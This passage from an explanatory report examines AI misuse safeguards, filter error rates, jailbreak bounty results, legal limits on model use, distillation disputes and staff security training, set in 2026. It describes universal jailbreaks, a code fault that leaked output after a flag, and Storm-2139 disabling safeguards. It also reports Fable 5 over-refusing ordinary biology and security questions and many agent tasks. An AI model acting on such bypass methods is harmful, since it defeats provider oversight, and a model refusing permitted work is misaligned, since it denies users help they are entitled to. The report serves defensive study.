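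The gain in robustness is plausible but less certain than the table suggests. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the old rate, they would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has had similar results across the industry. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, but that they could bypass every system they tested in some way. In February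 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Fable 5 had even stronger filters. When the model launched in June, Anthropic reported that participants in an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

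A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 32% under one disguising attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two suggests that a more skilful attacker could preserve more of the model's capability.

Jailbreaks will keep turning up, so providers need to decide which ones to treat as urgent. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

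### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. Even a good filter can produce this result, because harmful requests are so rare that a tiny error rate on harmless ones creates far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The best system in the table flags 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 requests a day here. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, 98% of its flags would be false.

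A provider that blocks every flagged request turns away about 105 honest requests for each harmful one it stops. That is easily justified if the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon and an honest user loses a few minutes, but hard to justify if the harm is minor. Fable falls back to a weaker model, which makes each false alarm less of a problem for the honest user.

Suspending an account harms the user much more than blocking a request, so one flag is weak grounds for it. Several flags are better evidence, but false alarms are concentrated among certain users. If they were random and hit one request in 1,000, an honest user who makes 20 requests a day would have about one chance in 900,000 of getting three on the same day. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day has a much higher chance, so a rule that picks out persistent attackers will also pick out some specialists.

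The volume of flags also limits human review. At two minutes per flag, 10,000 flags would keep about 42 people busy for a full working day, nearly all of it spent reading honest people's conversations. Reviewers therefore need a way to decide what to read first. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation just after it answers and returns the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

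At 10 million conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate means 100,000 false flags, so sorting them from real misuse depends mostly on the priority score. The 78% also measures agreement with another model, which may itself miss misuse. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that some misuse is visible only across many requests, and that Anthropic now has a tool in public beta that looks for it while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

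### Who gets blocked by mistake

An average false-alarm rate can understate how often a filter wrongly blocks people in a few professions. If all 10,000 false alarms in the example fell on the 1% of requests that concern riskier parts of medicine and security, the filter would block a tenth of those requests. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions related to chemistry.

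Fable 5's launch was an extreme case. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

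Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

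In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology-related queries. Users should now get Fable's own answers to most everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and clinicians get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

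When the system switches models, an untested replacement may write some of a hospital's discharge letters, possibly without anyone noticing. During Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It switched models partway through, and the notice of the switch appeared in a separate log event instead of in the response. Hospital software that read only the response would miss the notice, so it should record which model wrote each letter.

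### Whether layers add up

Providers usually combine several limits, expecting one to catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if half of the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second, together they miss 5%. To find out which applies, the provider has to test the second filter on the attacks that got past the first, rather than test each filter separately.

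Sharma and colleagues added their layers one at a time and tested them on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards, probably a low figure because testers had reworded the questions to get past the filters. Adding refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The prompt classifier therefore let through one in seven of the remaining attacks, and the output classifier one in four. If the output classifier on its own would also have let through one in seven, and the two classifiers' errors were independent, only about 0.3% of the prompts would have succeeded. The higher actual figure may mean that the classifiers miss some of the same attacks, or that the output classifier is weaker on these prompts.

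Cunningham and colleagues measured overlap more directly, by checking how closely different filters agreed on which attacks were most suspicious in about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. Two external classifiers, both language models that read text, agreed with each other more than the better one agreed with the probe. Combining the better classifier with the probe also stopped clearly more attacks than combining it with the other classifier. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same data they used for the test, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. A second filter seems to add most when it uses different information from the first.

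By that reasoning, self-assessment has a weakness, since a prompt that misleads the model may also mislead its assessment of the conversation. However, self-assessment found misuse that other methods missed, which shows that this does not always happen.

Layers can also fail together because of the ordinary software around them. In one apparent universal jailbreak from the first bounty programme, the classifier flagged the output, but a fault in the surrounding code let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Extra classifiers would have failed in the same way if they relied on that code to stop the text.

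Rate limits and suspensions rely on request counts and account history, so they should share fewer errors with a classifier. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can keep trying will succeed after 20 attempts on average. If the provider suspends the account after three blocked attempts, the chance of success falls to about 14% per account. The attacker then needs more accounts, which are harder to get where the provider checks identities. This is close to Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. The three-attempt rule would also suspend the toxicologist, unless a person reviewed her case first.

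### The same words from different people

A filter that checks only the wording of a request can't distinguish between users who ask the same thing for different reasons. A toxicologist treating an overdose and a man planning to poison his wife might both ask how much of a heart drug is fatal, and a security tester might send the same request as a thief. More training data won't help, and moving the filter's threshold reduces either wrongful refusals or missed attacks only by increasing the other. Anthropic gives similar examples from scientific research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom.

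The toxicologist could add that she is a doctor, but the poisoner could make the same claim. Models differ in how readily they accept such claims. According to Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model.

The content of a request sometimes gives a clue about who is making it. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but its filters block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software ships. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule is sensible on average, but it also blocks a hospital that wants to check an infusion pump whose maker keeps the source code private.

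Otherwise the information has to come from outside the text, as it does in the verified tiers. The hospital already has much of it. Its record system can show that a toxicologist asked about the heart drug while she had an overdose patient's chart open, but the provider may receive only the text of her question. The hospital could send her role with the request, and a provider that trusted the hospital's logins could relax the filter for her.

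## Legal limits on use

Legal limits can depend on why somebody sent a request, whereas a filter can check only the request's words. A judge can consider the sender's reasons using evidence such as bank records, witnesses and hospital logs. For example, US health-privacy law makes it a crime for a nurse to open her former husband's chart without a work reason, and allows a longer sentence if she meant to harm him. But judges act after the event, so a legal limit prevents harm only by deterring people.

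### Kinds of legal limit

| Kind | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Anyone who opens an account | The provider | Closed account, rarely a lawsuit |
| Usage policy | Account holders, and through them their own users | The provider, against its customer | Blocked requests, suspension |
| Negotiated contract | The parties who signed it | Either party | Termination, damages |
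| Licence on a downloadable model | Anyone who accepts it in order to use the model | The model's maker | Loss of the licence, a lawsuit |
| Regulation | Whoever the rule names, with or without their agreement | A public authority | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a product |
| Criminal law | Everyone within the state's jurisdiction | Prosecutors | Prison, fines |

Terms of service are the standard contract that a user accepts when opening an account. They usually incorporate a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only under certain conditions. Breaking either is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The provider's practical remedy is to close the account, because a lawsuit costs money and requires finding the user.

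Large customers can negotiate the limits on their use. The US Department of Defense used Anthropic's model Claude under a policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The department's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

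A licence on a downloadable model applies to users its maker may never know about. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models prohibits certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use. Even a strict licence is hard to enforce because the maker cannot observe copies running on other people's machines. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a training program sets them rather than a person. If it does not, the maker has a claim only against people who accepted the licence, which may not include someone who got the file from a friend.

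### How one policy reaches the hospital's staff

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Anthropic as saying that its usage policy covers specified "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibits fraud outright. It allows healthcare uses whose output goes to consumers only if a qualified professional reviews the content first and the organisation discloses that it used AI.

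Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on Claude. Anthropic's contract is with the hospital and makes the hospital responsible for what its staff do through the account, so the hospital has to turn the policy into rules for staff. A doctor must read each letter before it goes to a patient, and the letter must include a note that software helped write it. These conditions may not apply to a letter to the family doctor, because its reader is another professional, but the hospital would be unwise to check it less carefully.

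The doctor has no contract with Anthropic. Her employment contract binds her, as does any agreement the hospital shows her when she logs in, but hospitals can easily neglect the login agreement. A hospital whose agreement, like Duke's, lists no forbidden uses could still dismiss the billing clerk for theft, but it would have more trouble disciplining someone for conduct that only the provider's policy forbids.

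The patient is not a party to any of these contracts. If a letter with a wrong dose reaches her before a doctor has read it, Anthropic can suspend the hospital's access, but she normally cannot enforce a contract between two other parties. She would have to sue the hospital for negligence.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, statute imposes some of these duties, so the parties cannot waive them by contract. Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must make it resistant to attempts to alter its behaviour, such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and to attacks that extract confidential information. The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and security, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce either, and how people should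 oversee it.

The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A breach by either can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

Under the Act, a hospital that builds an assistant on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that system, and owes both sets of duties. An assistant that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if it also recommended doses and therefore counted as a medical device that needs outside certification, or if the hospital used it to rank emergency patients.

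The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require the makers of the most powerful models to protect the models and the machines they run on, and the European Commission has been able to fine these makers since August 2026.

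### When a legal limit deters

For a legal limit to deter somebody, a victim or the provider has to detect the breach, investigators have to identify the offender, a court has to be able to reach him, and the penalty has to exceed what he gains. The first three are chances, so for an offender who calculates:

chance of detection × chance of identification × chance that a court can reach him × penalty > gain

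The billing clerk who put his own bank details on patients' letters is a good candidate for deterrence. Patients will complain when the hospital asks them to pay again, the account number leads to him, and he lives near the court. If detection, identification and prosecution each have a 90% chance of success, his overall chance of being punished is about 73%, so a penalty worth 1.4 times the gain is enough to deter him. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

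Suppose a foreign offender resells stolen access to a model, and the three conditions for punishment have chances of 50%, 20% and 5%. The overall chance of punishment is then 0.5%, so the penalty must be worth 200 times the gain to deter the offender. These figures are invented, and many offenders do not calculate. Still, one unlikely condition can make punishment unlikely even if the others are met, and raising the maximum sentence does little if no court can reach the offender.

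### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. Members had collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed on public sites, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). They used the credentials to enter services including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and disabled some of the safeguards. They then sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

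The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February the company named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* lists seven more defendants without names. The Record reported that Microsoft had also found two suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of criminal investigations.

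Microsoft detected the scheme and identified at least some of the people behind it. Whether the third condition is met depends on the defendant. American prosecutors can reach defendants in Illinois and Florida and could ask Britain to extradite a suspect, but a judgment against a man in Iran has almost no effect unless he travels.

The clearest result was the loss of the website. Microsoft did not report an arrest or a payment in its announcement. The seizure mattered because it disrupted the business without anyone having to appear in court. It probably worked more as a judge-authorised technical limit than as a punishment, and another seller with newly leaked credentials could start again.

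### Foreign companies that distil American models

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) notes that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is standard practice at every AI laboratory. The dispute is over claims by US officials and AI companies that Chinese companies used large networks of false accounts to distill American models. Two US statutes are relevant, but neither fits well.

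The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court heard the case of a police sergeant who had looked up a number plate for money, and held that someone entitled to open a database does not break the Act by using it for a bad purpose. Whether the Act applies therefore depends largely on how someone gained access. Storm-2139's use of stolen credentials fits the Act well. Using false accounts to get round a regional ban plausibly fits too, but less certainly. A company that buys an account in its own name and trains a model on the answers has probably only broken a contract. For the same reason, the Act probably does not cover the billing clerk, who was entitled to use the assistant.

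The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue anyone who acquires it by improper means, which include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering. A model provider would have a strong case over stolen weights but a weak one over outputs, because it sells those to its customers. The provider would also have to prove a technical link between the outputs and the rival model's abilities, according to *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”*, an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026).

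Detection and identification seem to be the easier conditions here. On 22 July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). No court has tested the accusation. An American court could rule against Moonshot but would struggle to collect anything in China.

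Sanctions avoid this difficulty, since the government can impose them without a trial or the defendant's presence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them the day before Kratsios spoke. By October, though, the US government had not put any Chinese laboratory on its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list. In November a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) still recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

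The gain from distillation may be very large. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, believes distillers can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. Harrigan was promoting his own bill, and Fedasiuk thinks Washington overrates how much Chinese progress owes to distillation. But even a modest saving is worth having if the expected penalty is close to zero. A later penalty would also leave Kimi K3 in circulation, because it is an open-weight model.

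### The bills in Congress

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would make sanctions more likely. As introduced in April, it would require the government to assess within 180 days which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" and to publish their names on a State Department website. Officials would then vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the American property of any entity the assessments identify.

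The bill defines unauthorised extraction as an attack if it circumvents access controls, relies on fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model. The third condition requires no deception, so a company that bought an account in its own name could face federal sanctions for a breach of contract. The introduced text also reaches well beyond China and Russia, because it treats any foreign person who attempts such an attack as an "entity of concern". Read literally, that includes a graduate student in Paris who trains a small model on Claude's answers.

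The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics want a narrower test requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, since companies write their own terms and change them often. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name, so that the list does not depend on AI companies' claims about their rivals. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but asks for changes that would spare legitimate research. Fedasiuk would also punish the fraud but not distillation, and thinks existing law already allows this.

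The narrower test would be harder to meet, because fraud is harder to prove than a breach of terms, and a company could avoid it by buying outputs from a middleman with genuine accounts. The bill would close part of that gap by covering foreign middlemen who knowingly provide accounts to get round location rules. The narrower definition still seems to me a better basis for sanctions than a clause that each company can rewrite overnight.

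The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none after a meeting on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $35 million in spending through 2031. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

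Harrigan's bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, is milder. It would have NIST define a distillation attack, distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers, and write voluntary standards for preventing attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The standards would carry no penalties, but an agreed definition could help courts and sanctions officials later. The Senate has its own distillation bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, which went to the banking committee in August. Another bill would let AI companies share information about attacks, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

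### Whether laboratories can object to what they did themselves

American laboratories trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and many writers and publishers are suing them. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", but the government calls it a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models.

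The comparison is awkward for the laboratories because they have a weaker legal claim to their models' outputs than a novelist has to a novel. US copyright requires a human author, and providers' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. If learning from a novel is fair use, learning from a chatbot's answer should be at least as defensible under copyright law.

The laboratories can reply that they object to how distillers got the outputs. A distiller agrees to terms and breaks them, often under a false name, whereas much of the writing the laboratories trained on was on the open web. Critics answer that many websites also had terms against copying, and that some AI companies used pirated books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company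 later settled with authors for $1.5 billion.

The same separation would let a laboratory object to false accounts and stolen credentials without contradicting itself, but it gives much less support for objecting to training itself. Even the fraud argument depends partly on the laboratories' own rules, since a Chinese company needs a false name only because the provider refuses to serve it under its real one. But a seller is generally free to choose its customers, and the excluded company is free to build its own model.

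### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, everyone knew who the customer was and American courts had jurisdiction, but violations were hard to detect. The California court called the usage policy for defence work "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Software in the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

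The department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it told the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not safe for either. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

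On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no plausible basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

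On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic's August victory did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, MeriTalk reported, and by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers.

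The department objected to having the two restrictions at all, though it was not accused of breaking them. A contractual limit lasts only as long as the customer accepts it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. If that is true, the restrictions probably affected which model the department uses more than how it uses models. A statute against the same uses would bind the department regardless of supplier, though someone would still have to detect a breach.

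### Researchers who probe without permission

Providers' terms also bind people who look for weaknesses to report. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids jailbreaking without the company's authorisation. Someone willing to commit fraud will ignore that rule, so it may mainly restrain people who would have told Anthropic what they found.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and proposed that providers give researchers legal and technical protection. Providers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws. They would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, with independent vetting or a fair appeal to settle doubtful cases. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, which shows that the worry is common, but nobody has measured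 how much research the terms prevent.

Providers have reasons to hesitate about the exemption. Thieves would claim it too, and anyone could use a technique that a researcher publishes until the provider fixes the flaw. Providers also already offer other routes, such as bounties and verified tiers. However, invited testers examine only what the provider asks them to, and a retired programmer with no employer cannot enter the higher tiers.

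A safe harbour could depend on conduct, which a provider or a judge can assess afterwards. It might cover people who report privately, take nobody's data and stop once they have demonstrated the flaw. Providers would probably lose little by making a legal promise on those terms. Account suspension is harder to address, because automatic systems close accounts before anyone has asked what the user was doing.

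American law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the platforms' control over access, not from the ban.

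The hospital has a similar problem. To learn whether a hostile email can make its assistant forward a chart, it has to send one, and the provider's terms may not clearly allow that. A large hospital can negotiate a contract that permits testing, but a small clinic on standard terms would have to ask for permission. An outsider who suspects a flaw in the clinic's assistant would need permission from both the clinic and the provider.

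## Teaching users to protect the system and its data

The threat of punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes, because people who make them don't realise they are doing anything wrong. Education is the usual remedy, and at the hospital it mainly has to address four errors: pasting patient details into a chatbot the hospital hasn't approved, sharing a login or typing it into a fake page, trusting a dose or link in the assistant's output without checking it, and approving the assistant's proposed action without reading it.

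Education gives people knowledge before they need it, which distinguishes it from a warning, a policy or a safer design. Suppose the assistant has addressed a discharge letter to the wrong practice. A course could have taught the doctor to check addresses. A warning could remind her just before she sends the letter. A policy could require her to check, and let the hospital discipline her if she doesn't. A safer design would send letters only to the practice listed in the patient's record, so it would block this one whatever the doctor knew or did.

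### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The best evidence on security training concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a harmful link or give up a password. An attacker with a doctor's password could ask the hospital's AI assistant about her patients.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and ran eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page. Some pages were plain text and others took the reader through questions, and some discussed the email the person had fallen for. In the control group, clicking the link led to an ordinary error page.

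The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. With nearly 4,000 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small compared with the differences between emails. A fake request about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8%, so an attacker can raise the click rate far more by writing a better email than the hospital can lower it by training staff. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven fake emails before falling for the last.

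Staff also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This comparison was not randomised and could not detect a benefit that never faded. Such a benefit is unlikely, though, because earlier research found that people's scores on security quizzes usually fall back within months.

One reason for the weak effect is that few people read the training pages. Over half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one but did not finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. However, those who finished a plain-text page did no better than those who closed it, which is some evidence against that explanation.

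Anti-phishing training has mostly had disappointing results in field trials. Earlier laboratory studies were more encouraging, but their volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that people who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than people who did not. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly, but emails that merely warned of consequences worked as well. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. According to the follow-up, training may also make people overconfident.

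All these trials measured clicks on emails. No comparable trial seems to exist for courses on using AI assistants, so the evidence on the other errors is mostly about how often people make them.

### One slip among a thousand people

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 staff, and each has a 1% chance of a serious slip in any month. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

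Better training would lower the 1%, with these results:

| Monthly chance of a slip, per person | Expected slips per month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.9%, roughly the relative improvement at UC San Diego Health | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

Halving the chance of a slip prevents five slips a month, but an attacker who needs only one would still wait about six days instead of three. To make a month without slips likely, training would have to cut the chance more than tenfold, and none of the phishing trials showed an effect close to that size. Real slips also cluster, because a convincing email sent to everyone fools many people at once.

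The benefit of halving users' mistakes depends on how much damage each mistake does. If each one exposes a single patient's letter, halving them harms about half as many patients. But if any stolen login opens every record in the hospital, the records will almost certainly still leak. Training therefore helps most where the software already limits what a single mistake can expose.

### Unapproved tools

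In the best-known case, Samsung discovered in 2023 that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. It responded by banning generative AI tools for its staff (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). "Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved.

Such use is now common. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. People who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

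*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a survey of 1,005 British family doctors. A quarter used generative AI in their practice, and most of those used ChatGPT. About 95% of the doctors had received no training in such tools. Doctors who had received training reported higher use, as did those whose employers had banned the tools. The comparison is weak because only 35 doctors reported a ban and about 50 reported training, and employers may ban tools because their staff already use them. Still, the survey provides no evidence that a ban alone works.

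Some users break rules because they don't know about them, which education can fix. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues point out in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026) that EU law requires an assessment of AI tools before anyone uses them for clinical purposes, and that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have not had one. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis may be breaking this rule without knowing it.

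Often, though, people know the rule but break it to get their work done. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, notes that customer data can end up in unapproved tools when employees lack convenient approved ones. A doctor with twenty letters to write will probably use whatever is quickest, so a good approved assistant may keep more records out of public chatbots than a training course would.

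An approved tool can also leak data. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 400 security managers at British and American companies. Of these managers, 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. Among organisations with an incident, 77% said an approved tool was involved. BlackFog, the security company that commissioned the survey, benefits from alarming figures, and approved tools may be involved often simply because people use them often. Staff still need to learn that approval of a tool doesn't mean they can paste any data into it.

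### Warnings in the chat window

A warning can reach people as they make a decision, if they notice it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each carried out three tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, the agent wrote a medical report from a questionnaire that someone had tampered with. Among participants who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people while its tables list 183, 60 and 60, but the order is plausible.

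The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the proportion of people who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task, so it may offer little protection when an assistant sends email. Such an alert also requires software that can recognise suspicious output, and when the output is clearly suspicious, the software could block the action instead of warning the user.

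Many participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took these warnings as a sign that the system was careful. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it, so a course that mainly tells clinicians that AI is risky would probably change little.

Warnings about what people type look more promising. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students used a simulated ChatGPT with and without a panel that flagged sensitive information before they sent it, and they disclosed less with the panel. Users can act on such a warning immediately, for example by deleting a name. But the panel did not yet detect health details, which a hospital would most need it to flag.

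### Approving without reading

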